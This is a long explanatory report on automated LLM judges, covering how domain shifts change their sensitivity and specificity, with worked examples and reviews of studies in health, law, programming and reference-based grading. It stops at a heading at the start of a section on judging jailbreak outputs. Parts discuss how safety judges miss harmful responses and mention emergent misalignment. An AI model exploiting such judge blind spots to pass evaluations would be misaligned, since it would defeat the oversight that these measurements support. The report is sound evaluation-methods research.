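# Automated judges across domains: when a change in the evaluator looks like a change in the model

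## What an automated judge measures, and how its errors can look like a change in the model

An automated judge is a language model or trained classifier that scores or compares another model's outputs. Researchers and developers use such judges to estimate how often a chatbot answers correctly, invents a fact or complies with a dangerous request. They then compare these estimates between models, between English and Swahili prompts, or between medical and legal questions. Each estimate depends on both the evaluated model's behavior and the judge's errors. Either can change when the evaluation moves to new material, and a reader cannot tell which one did from the score alone.

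In this report, a domain is the field, topic, language, task type or source of outputs that the evaluated items come from. Judge shift is a change in the same judge's error rates when the domain or the evaluated model changes. It matters most for claims about alignment generalization, which is how much behaviour trained in one domain, good or bad, appears in others. This is because such claims nearly always rely on a judge's estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in at least two domains, whether the behaviour is a trained habit of refusing or emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task).

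### The forms a judge can take

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic set-up in which an evaluator combines the item with a context, usually a prompt that states the criteria, and the judge model generates an evaluation from both. In a pass/fail format, the judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. With a rating scale, it returns a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some versions allow ties, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds listwise judging, in which the judge evaluates more than two items together.

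Any of these can come with or without a reference answer, which can make a large difference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then included that solution in the judging prompt as a reference. GPT-4 could often solve a problem, then, but still misjudge a faulty solution to it.

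The format also limits what a score can show. A pairwise win rate only compares two models, so it can stay at 50% even if both get much worse in a new domain. A pass rate can show that decline, so the arithmetic below uses pass/fail judging. It also applies to ratings if a cut-off converts them to pass or fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the same equation holds for win rates, with the share of cases in which people prefer a given model in place of the share of acceptable responses.

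### Why evaluators use judges, and what MT-Bench found

Before language models could grade, evaluators had to choose between human experts and automatic metrics. Experts read carefully, but they are slow and expensive and do not always agree. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that an output shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing. But Gu and colleagues point out that these metrics do badly on open-ended writing, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. A language model can grade thousands of responses against a written rubric and attach an explanation to each verdict.

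Much of the early confidence in automated judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions in their benchmark, MT-Bench, which covers eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then voted on pairs of answers, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. Where both voters picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from these results.

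The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people is a real result, but it is narrower than its reputation suggests. It leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those included, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement also depended on which models were compared, rising from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. Many of the comparisons were easy because the models included LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. The study also focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety, a limitation noted in its discussion, so it gives little support for using a judge to detect harmful content.

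*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that simple scorers using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore get a good part of its agreement with those votes from features that accompany quality in that set of answers but may not elsewhere. For example, a judge that relies on length will do well in a domain where longer answers tend to be better and badly in one where they tend to be padded, with no change to the judge.

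### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A single agreement figure combines two kinds of error that push a score in opposite directions, so the analysis has to separate them. Here the human labels are the standard, and θ (theta) is the share of responses that people would accept.

- Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of truly acceptable responses that the judge passes.
- Specificity, written q0, is the share of truly unacceptable responses that the judge fails.
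- Youden's J is q1 + q0 − 1. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that carries no information has J = 0.

Studies of harmful content often count harmful responses as "positives", which swaps sensitivity and specificity relative to the definitions used here. J is the same under either convention.

These rates have an advantage over plain accuracy, which *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. Sensitivity concerns only the acceptable responses and specificity only the unacceptable ones, so neither depends by definition on how many of each the sample holds. Accuracy does, and so do the F1 score (a common summary of how well a classifier finds the positives) and Cohen's kappa (agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance). For example, a judge that passes everything is useless, but its accuracy is 90% on a set where 90% of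 the responses are acceptable and 50% on a set where half are. On both sets, q1 = 1, q0 = 0 and J = 0.

### From the true rate to the score

Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The judge passes 855 of the acceptable responses and 10 of the 100 unacceptable ones, for a total of 865. The evaluator therefore reports a pass rate of 86.5%, although 90% of the responses are acceptable.

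In general, the observed pass rate p is the acceptable responses that the judge correctly passes plus the unacceptable ones that it wrongly passes:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives an equivalent form:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

This is a straight line that starts at 1 − q0, the share of passes that even a model with no acceptable responses gets, and rises with slope J. Collot and colleagues stress that if error rates stay constant, a judge therefore shrinks every difference to J times its true size. With J = 0.85, a real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 8.5.

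Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the score overstates the true rate θ when θ is below (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1) and understates it when θ is above that point. For the judge in the example, the crossover is at about 67%, so a model that is right 90% of the time scores too low and one that is right 40% of the time scores too high. An evaluator who knows q0 and q1 can correct the score by solving the equation for θ, but these values are hard to know for a particular domain.

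### Splitting a difference between two domains

Let A be the familiar domain and B the new one, each with its own true rate and judge error rates. The observed difference is p_B − p_A, and we want to know how much of it comes from the model.

An intermediate figure helps. Imagine that the judge made errors in B at exactly the rates it had in A. The score in B would then be θ_B·q1A + (1 − θ_B)(1 − q0A). Going from A's actual score to this imagined one changes only the true rate, so the step equals J_A(θ_B − θ_A). Going from the imagined score to B's actual score changes only the judge's error rates. Adding the two steps gives the whole difference:

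p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + [θ_B(q1B − q1A) + (1 − θ_B)(q0A − q0B)]

The term before the bracket is the real part, as the judge in A would have measured it, and the bracket is the judge part. Inside the bracket, a loss of sensitivity in B lowers the score because the judge fails more good answers, and a loss of specificity raises it because the judge passes more bad ones. A judge can therefore get worse in both respects without changing the score.

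**A false drop.** A model gives acceptable responses 90% of the time in both domain A and domain B. The judge has q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.90 in A, but q1 = 0.80 and q0 = 0.70 in B.

- Score in A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%
- Score in B: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 75.0%

The score falls by 11.5 points even though the model has not changed. Lower sensitivity subtracts 13.5 points (0.90 × −0.15), and lower specificity adds 2 (0.10 × 0.20). More data would not fix this, because the usual 95% interval accounts only for sampling error. With 1,000 responses in each domain, the interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 15 points. With 10,000, it would be narrower but centered on the same wrong number.

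This time the model does get worse, from 90% acceptable in A to 80% in B. The judge has the same rates in A as before but is more lenient in B, with q1 = 0.97 and q0 = 0.45, which hides the drop.

- Score in A: 86.5%, as before
- Score in B: 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 88.6%

The share of unacceptable responses has doubled, yet the score has risen by 2.1 points. The real change in the responses lowered the score by 8.5 points, but the judge's higher sensitivity added 1.6 and its much lower specificity added 9.0. The judge in B still agrees with people on 86.6% of responses, which would look respectable beside the MT-Bench figure. Overall agreement doesn't reveal the problem because the errors are mostly among the unacceptable responses, which make up only a fifth of the sample. The judge now passes more than half of them.

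The exact shares depend on which judge is used to measure the real part, which is a matter of convention. Using B's judge, and therefore J_B, would split the same 2.1 points into −4.2 from the model and +6.3 from the judge. With either choice, the model got worse and the judge's leniency more than made up for it.

Both patterns occur in practice. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge a smaller model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judge was given the question and the reasoning of the smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, without its final answer, and was asked to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the same judge and prompt for every subject.

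| Subject | True accuracy | Judge's score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 73.8% | 77.6% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Engineering | 39.3% | 47.6% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The model's accuracy rose by 2.8 points from maths to biology, but its score fell by 7.7. From maths to law, its accuracy dropped by 40 points, to less than half, but its score fell by only 5.3. A reader who saw only the middle column would conclude that the model handles law about as well as maths.

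Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate third of the questions, and some estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for specificity in biology runs from 0.21 to 0.49. The true accuracies and the scores do not depend on those estimates. The answer key also counts a response as correct if it reaches the right letter by bad reasoning, and a judge may be right to fail such a response. That could explain part of the lost sensitivity in biology, but not the errors in law, where the judge passed about 72% of the wrong answers. A stronger judge, Gemma 4 31B, did better but still measured the 40-point drop from maths to law as 23 points.

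### Three changes that one score runs together

Domains can differ, first, in how common bad responses are. This is the change in θ that the evaluator hopes to measure, but it also affects how accurate the judge appears. When 90% of responses are acceptable, two thirds of the responses failed by the judge with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.90 are truly bad. When 99% are acceptable, the same judge wrongly fails about 50 good responses in every 1,000 and correctly fails about 9 bad ones, so only about 15% of its failures are truly bad. Someone who spot-checked the failures in each domain would think the judge had become much less accurate in the second, although its error rates were the same in both.

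The judge's own errors can change too. That is judge shift, and the bracket in the equation captures it.

People in the new domain may also count different things as good. A blunt answer may be right for a programmer and wrong for a grieving relative, and a summary that satisfies a general reader may leave out what a lawyer needs. Then θ_A and θ_B are shares of two different things, and their difference does not measure a change in behaviour, even if both numbers are exact. For example, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different follow-up prompts. One prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, as if the thing existed. A model that then described the film was following instructions, so the same words no longer counted as the same failure. Crayton set that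 comparison aside because better scoring cannot fix it.

A change of standard is easy to mistake for judge shift because both increase disagreement between the judge and people. Telling them apart requires reading the human labellers' instructions, which are often poor. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, to validate judges on fluency. One paper gave the judge the benchmark's definition of fluency with irrelevant material added, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The human raters had scored summaries from 1 to 5 while comparing five side by side, whereas the judges assessed single summaries or pairs on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. If the meaning of "fluent" varies this much within one benchmark, we can't assume that "acceptable" means the same thing across countries or professions.

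### Why the same judge and prompt do not fix the error rates

An automated judge may behave differently across datasets even when the evaluator keeps its model and prompt fixed. Lee and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. They justify this assumption by the common practice of using one judge and one prompting strategy throughout, but they note that it can fail if response length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in different datasets.

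The reason is that sensitivity and specificity are averages over the responses in a domain. Suppose a judge passes 98% of short acceptable answers and 70% of long ones in every domain. Its sensitivity is 95% in a domain where nine in ten acceptable answers are short, and 80% in one where about a third are. Those are the two sensitivities from the false drop above, yet the judge has not changed. Freezing a judge keeps its treatment of any given response constant, but its error rates also depend on the mix of responses, which varies by domain.

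In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdict on two very similar answers stayed the same when their order was swapped. It did for 86% of the pairs in maths and coding, but for 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and they warn that confident verdicts on maths and coding often were. Still, a judge that is affected by answer order much less in one subject than in another is unlikely to have the same error rates in both. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reported that judges agree fairly well on visible features, such as whether a response to a violent prompt is a refusal, and much less on whether it is safe or culturally sensitive. The language and style of the response also affected the inconsistency. The study compared judges with themselves and with each other, so it cannot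 show which verdicts were right, only that some must be wrong where judges disagree.

In many evaluation pipelines, the mix of responses also affects which component does the scoring. In Crayton's study, simple rules scored the clear responses and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. If a follow-up prompt produces more ambiguous responses, the language model scores a larger share, and the pipeline's overall error rate can change even if neither component does. In a balanced check of 288 responses, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916, which most readers would accept. Crayton counts unsupported claims as positives. Converted to the terms used here, sensitivity ranged from 67% under one prompt to 97% under another. With 48 responses per prompt, that range is uncertain, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates.

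The matched comparison is better evidence. On 300 cases, a follow-up that merely expressed confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. When a separate language model relabelled the same responses, the effect was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Labels from another developer's rater also gave an effect of 2.3 points. The study shows that the headline result depended on the scorer, but it does not establish the true effect because no person labelled the responses.

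A judge's error rate can change even when the domain doesn't. On the same biology questions, Mistral Large, acting as judge, passed 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but its raw score from the judge was 12.7 points lower. The same problem can affect a comparison of one model before and after fine-tuning, even with identical prompts, because fine-tuning can change the length, tone and layout of the answers as well as what it was meant to change.

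## Checking the record: how well judges agree with people in different fields

Researchers usually check a judge in a new field by asking specialists to grade some of the same outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. They should compare that rate with how often the specialists agree with each other. If a judge agrees with dietitians 67% of the time, it is nearly as good as a dietitian if dietitians agree with each other 75% of the time, but much worse if they agree 95% of the time.

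The studies below cover health, law, programming and general question answering. Their agreement figures differ widely, but so do their tasks, judges and measures, and the field alone rarely explains the difference.

### Health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of diet and mental health advice. They wrote 25 questions for each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then picked the better answer to each question in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field, agreement rose to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with each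 other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

With 25 questions, each question counts for 4 percentage points, which equals both the gain from the expert prompt and the difference between the two fields. A 95% interval around 68% would run from about 48% to 83%. So the study gives little reason to think GPT-4 judged diet better than mental health. It gives somewhat better evidence that GPT-4 fell short of the experts, because that gap appeared in both fields and with both prompts.

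In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted something short that a patient could follow. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry. The experts also objected to answers they considered harmful, such as one that suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. The expert prompt didn't reliably help. On questions about clarity in mental health, it lowered agreement from 70% to 40%, although that category had only about ten questions.

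That experiment was from 2024, and the judge it used is now old. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader, more recent review of 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. It compared 13 that reported a rate of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Judges generally did better on tightly defined tasks. In one study, a judge checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. In another, which used a more subjective rubric for mental health counselling, agreement was 73%. A panel of four models had the highest agreement when scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. GPT-5.2 had the lowest when deciding whether a link between two biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or no match.

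This pattern is plausible, but the review cannot establish its cause, because the judges and the experts changed along with the tasks. The 13 studies may also overstate how well judges agree with experts in general. They include only studies that checked a judge against experts and reported the result in this form, and a team that found poor agreement had less reason to keep the judge and publish.

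### Law

Legal reasoning is a harder test because a good answer has to apply the right rule and also weigh the facts as a court would. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One of their three prompts gave no guidance on legal method, another set out an expert's step-by-step method, and the third had the model work out a method from the Court's own guide. Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated 60 of the assessments, drawn from 22 cases, with the Court's reasoning beside them. Three automated judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed the same protocol.

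The judges agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether each of the four expected legal steps was present. Nearly every assessment contained nearly every step, though, so a judge that always answered "present" would also have scored well. The judges' ratings of how comprehensively the model had carried out each step correlated only weakly with the students' average ratings, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude.

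The three judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09 for the students (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An evaluator with only the judges would have found this agreement reassuring, even though it reflected little of what the students thought. The judges barely agreed on conciseness even among themselves, with an alpha of 0.08.

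Although agreement on single responses was weak, the judges and students both ranked the expert's method first, the method drawn from the guide second and the unguided prompt last. Two rankings of three prompts would match by chance one time in six, so the ranking alone is modest evidence, but the gap in comprehensiveness between the best and worst prompts was also similar, at 0.52 points for the judges and 0.50 for the students.

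This is encouraging for anyone comparing prompts on one kind of case. Comparing fields depends more on absolute scores, which varied with the judge. On the five-point scale for conciseness, Claude's scores averaged 0.54 points below the students' scores, and DeepSeek's averaged 0.44 above them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, tested automated judges on Chinese criminal law. They were training a model to predict prison sentences and used a judge to reward it for identifying the facts that matter, such as the amount stolen or whether the defendant confessed. To test the judge, they had three legal experts rate the model's lists of these facts for 200 cases on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen3-32B's ratings correlated with the experts' combined score at 0.59, DeepSeek-V3's at 0.45 and GPT-4o's at 0.32. The correlation among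 the experts was 0.64.

All three judges rated the same lists under the same instructions, so the spread here comes from the choice of judge. Qwen3-32B came close to the human figure, but a team that picked GPT-4o for its general reputation would have trained its model on a much poorer signal.

### Programming feedback

A single agreement rate or correlation does not show which mistakes a judge makes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured separately how well judges accepted valid comments and rejected invalid ones. They took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write feedback on them. Human experts marked each comment from six of those models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might recommend a wrong fix or mention code the student never wrote. All 14 models then judged the comments the experts had marked.

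Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments (high sensitivity) but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (very low specificity).

Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The typical judge, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its accuracy is therefore lower, about 82%, but its Youden's J is higher, 0.37 compared with 0.21 for the typical judge.

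A judge with a J of 0.21 shows only about a fifth of the real difference between models. By the human labels, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback was valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a gap of almost 9 points. The typical judge would show a gap of less than 2. It would also pass 75% of the feedback from a model whose feedback was never valid. Fiedler's results showed similarly low specificity in law, so the problem is not limited to programming.

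Adding judges had limited benefit because they tended to make the same mistake of accepting invalid comments. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A rule that rejected a comment when at least four judges marked it invalid caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold.

In the same study, about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because the judge had not followed the output format. Repairing most of these cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8. Someone comparing two domains should therefore count the missing verdicts in each. If a judge fails to return a verdict more often in one domain, and the software counts missing verdicts as fails, the score there will drop for reasons unrelated to the evaluated model.

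### Checking answers against a reference

Judges agree most closely with people when they are given the right answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from six datasets, with questions ranging from reading comprehension to technical support and company documents. Three trained annotators and each judge compared every answer with a reference and marked it right, partly right or wrong. Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.81, and half of the 54 scored within or above the range that Han and colleagues treat as human-like.

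This is the strongest result for automated judges in this section, but the judge also had the easiest task, deciding only whether two texts gave the same answer. The annotators had also passed a 350-task pilot, which would have made them more consistent than people given only a rubric. The published figures pool all six datasets, so a judge could do well overall but badly on, say, questions about tables in PDFs.

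JUDGE-BENCH, a suite of 20 datasets from Bavaresco and colleagues (2024), is a better guide to that kind of variation. Han and colleagues report that it found large differences across models, the properties they judged and types of data. It recommended validating a judge against people for each use.

### Which of these figures can be compared

| Outputs | Judge | Items | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
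|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4, expert prompt | 25 pairs | Agreement | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4, expert prompt | 25 pairs | Agreement | 64% | 72% |
| Human-rights assessments, comprehensiveness (Raina and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 60 responses | Spearman correlation; alpha between people | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Chinese sentencing factors (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | 200 cases | Pearson correlation | 0.59 | 0.64 |
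| Answers with a reference (Han and colleagues) | Mixtral 8x22B | 1,994 answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | Most of 14 judges | About 6,000 comments | Sensitivity; specificity | Over 96%; under 25% | – |

The numbers in the fifth column are on different scales, so they don't show that judges are good at general questions, middling at diet and bad at human rights. Plain agreement depends on how many options there are and how common each one is, and kappa adjusts for this. Correlation measures only whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, regardless of how lenient or harsh the judge is.

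Different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same ratings. Yao and colleagues, in a study covered by the healthcare review, reported 80% agreement with a kappa of 0.59. The law students in the human-rights study were within one point of each other on comprehensiveness 87% of the time, yet their alpha was 0.09, because almost all the ratings were near the top of the scale, and when ratings vary that little, even small disagreements lower alpha sharply. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa was 0.45. This case matters most for comparisons between domains, because a judge that correlates equally well with people in two fields may still be harsher in one.

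Comparisons are safer within one study, where the researchers kept the measure fixed and changed one thing. The sentencing study, for example, kept the cases and changed the judge. It is less safe to compare GPT-4's 85% agreement in MT-Bench with its 68% on diet advice, because the questions, the models under comparison and the human raters all changed.

### When the judge cannot work out the answer

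In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 misjudged far fewer faulty maths solutions when it had a worked solution to compare them with. JudgeBench, a different benchmark from JUDGE-BENCH, tests judges on pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, with one answer in each pair objectively better. Han and colleagues report that many strong judges did only slightly better than chance on these pairs. A judge that can predict which of two chat replies people will like may still be unable to tell a correct proof from a flawed one.

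*Judge's Verdict* reports results that fit this explanation. When given a reference answer, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.73, the same as GPT-4o. Knowledge that would normally separate the two models mattered much less because the reference already contained it. This wasn't a controlled test, since nobody ran the judges without references, but it suggests that a judge's error rates can jump when an evaluation moves from a domain with reference answers to one without them.

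Judges can have trouble even when they have a reference to compare against. In the human-rights study, the judges followed a protocol based on comparing arguments with the Court's own reasoning, but they struggled to assess how complete an argument was. Raina and colleagues also describe a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, by Chlapanis and colleagues (2025), in which judges matched experts only when they used rubrics tied to specific passages of expert-annotated answers.

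One study in the healthcare review tested the same judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on original and altered medical concepts. The judge had to say whether each concept was valid, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the originals and 0.24 on the altered versions. It may have relied on recognising familiar terms, which worked less well on the altered concepts. Kappa also depends on the balance of valid and invalid concepts, so a different balance in the altered set could explain part of the drop. Measuring sensitivity and specificity on both sets would separate the two explanations.

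Sometimes a judge lacks information rather than ability. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label programming problems as easy, medium or hard after removing numerical details such as limits on the input size. GPT-4o labeled 83% of the 385 hard problems easy. It got 38% of all the labels right, compared with 86% for a conventional classifier that had the numbers. The comparison between the two methods is unfair because their inputs differed, but it suggests that missing details may lower a judge's accuracy.

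GPT-4o then wrote 385 "hard" problems and, when it reassessed them, labelled 384 of them medium. Its labels clearly depended on where the problems came from. Nobody measured how difficult the new problems were, so "medium" might have been the right label.

### When the judge was trained on other material

Some teams fine-tune a small model to judge instead of prompting a large one. The small model is cheaper, and its training examples can make it less prone to common biases. But those examples come from particular questions and models, and the judge may not do as well on others. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using verified answers instead of human labels.

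Their main experiment used olympiad-style maths problems. They sorted models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They collected pairs of solutions from each model, one correct and one incorrect, and a judge had to pick the correct one. They fine-tuned three base models with three training methods, which gave nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions and nine on the stronger group's.

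All nine judges trained on the weaker group did worse on solutions from the stronger group. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot, but two further comparisons show that this can't fully explain the drop.

Judges trained on strong models' solutions were always better at judging such solutions than judges that were not, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Both groups were tested on the same solutions, so the gap must come from the training data. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' solutions also did worse on weaker models' solutions than on strong models' solutions. Weaker models' mistakes should be easier to catch, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop.

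Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new solutions to problems from the judges' training set and on solutions to problems they had never seen. Nearly every judge did worse on the unseen problems, and the same pattern appeared in a second dataset, which spans subjects from law to psychology.

Judge shift can therefore affect a comparison between an old model and its successor even when the topic stays the same. Accuracy on pairs doesn't show which way the shift would move a pass rate. A judge that misses the new model's subtler mistakes would make its pass rate too high, and one that rejects correct but unfamiliar methods would make it too low.

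Updating a judge can improve it, but scores from before and after the update then come from different judges. Singh and colleagues further trained three judges on strong models' solutions, and all three improved. An evaluator who updates a judge needs to rescore the old outputs with the new version before comparing them with newer ones.

### When the experts disagree

Some disagreement between a judge and people comes from disagreement among the people. In one study in the healthcare review, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, because the two figures use different definitions of a match.

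Matching "at least one expert" is a generous standard. If a panel splits on a yes-or-no question, any verdict will match someone, so the judge is always counted as agreeing in the cases where its verdict means least. A verdict that matches the majority also matches at least one expert, so the 32-point difference consists of cases where the judge sided with a minority or where there was no majority. An evaluator who used the generous standard in one field and a majority vote in another could find a large drop in judge quality where there was none.

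Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can appear to do. In the human-rights study, the students' alpha of 0.09 means that their average rating was noisy. A standard formula for averaging raters gives that average a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that scored the true quality of every response perfectly would therefore correlate with the students' average at only roughly 0.5. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is better relative to that ceiling than to a perfect 1, though Claude's 0.16 is still low. The ceiling is approximate because alpha also counts differences in the students' strictness as disagreement.

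The study's human ratings of comprehensiveness are too noisy to distinguish well between a mediocre judge and a good one, so this result does not show that the judges are experts. More raters, or a rubric that spread the ratings across the scale, would help more than adding another judge.

### Other languages and longer records

Language may affect how well a judge agrees with experts. In the sentencing study, GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of Chinese legal experts much less than Qwen3-32B's did. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have seen fewer Chinese legal texts in training, but they did not test this. Qwen3-32B may also have been more familiar with the style of the lists of factors, which came from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family. Simple favouritism is a less likely explanation, because adding the same bonus to every list would not change the correlation.

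Language and subject also changed together. Chinese sentencing depends on local rules, such as the sum at which a province treats a fraud as "huge", and an automated judge could read Chinese perfectly without knowing them. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need the same cases and answers in two languages, rated by native readers of each. *Judge's Verdict* does not help separate the two effects, because all its annotators were based in North America and worked in English.

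Most of the agreement figures above concern a single written output, so they are weak evidence that a judge can assess a long record of what an AI agent did. To assess such a record, a judge has to follow events across many turns, and one early action can decide whether a later one was acceptable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, had a judge read entire simulated mediations and rate how far the parties had converged and how likely they were to end up in court. A judge could be excellent at assessing each statement in a mediation and still miss that the parties had agreed only on the surface.

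### Whether stronger judges have closed the gap

Several of the studies used capable 2026 models and still found problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed only weakly with the law students' ratings. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement rate in the healthcare review, and Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell sharply on altered concepts. These results don't show how much judges have improved, because an older judge might have done far worse on the same items.

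*Judge's Verdict* gives older and newer models the same test, and release date is a poor guide to how well they agree with people. Among OpenAI's models, kappa rose from 0.72 for GPT-4 to 0.81 for GPT-4.5, then fell to 0.72 for the chat version of GPT-5. Among Meta's, Llama 3 70B scored 0.81 and the later Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.71. Some of these declines may reflect a stricter judge that notices errors the annotators let through. Kappa counts that as disagreement, so it can fall even when the judge has improved.

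The programming study shows a clearer gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as many invalid comments as most of the other judges, and its higher J means it was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It still missed nearly half of the invalid comments and wrongly rejected 16% of the valid ones.

The stronger models released since these tests may well judge better, but they will also have to judge answers from stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to see. To measure progress, researchers would have to run old and new judges on the same human-labelled answers, including answers from current models. A new judge's high score on the answers that GPT-3.5 wrote for Szymanski and colleagues would not show how well it judges current models.

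## Judging harmful content: what happens when the prompts, models and topics change

Safety tests are hard to judge automatically. To find out whether a model will give harmful help, researchers send it jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals. Many of these prompts produce odd responses, such as half-refusals or role-play that sounds dangerous but contains nothing useful. A judge reads the responses, and the researchers compare jailbreak methods, models and defences by attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which the judge flagged at least one response.

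In the terms used so far, specificity is the share of harmful responses the judge flags, and sensitivity is the share of harmless responses it passes. A false alarm is a harmless response the judge flags.

### The audit and its labels

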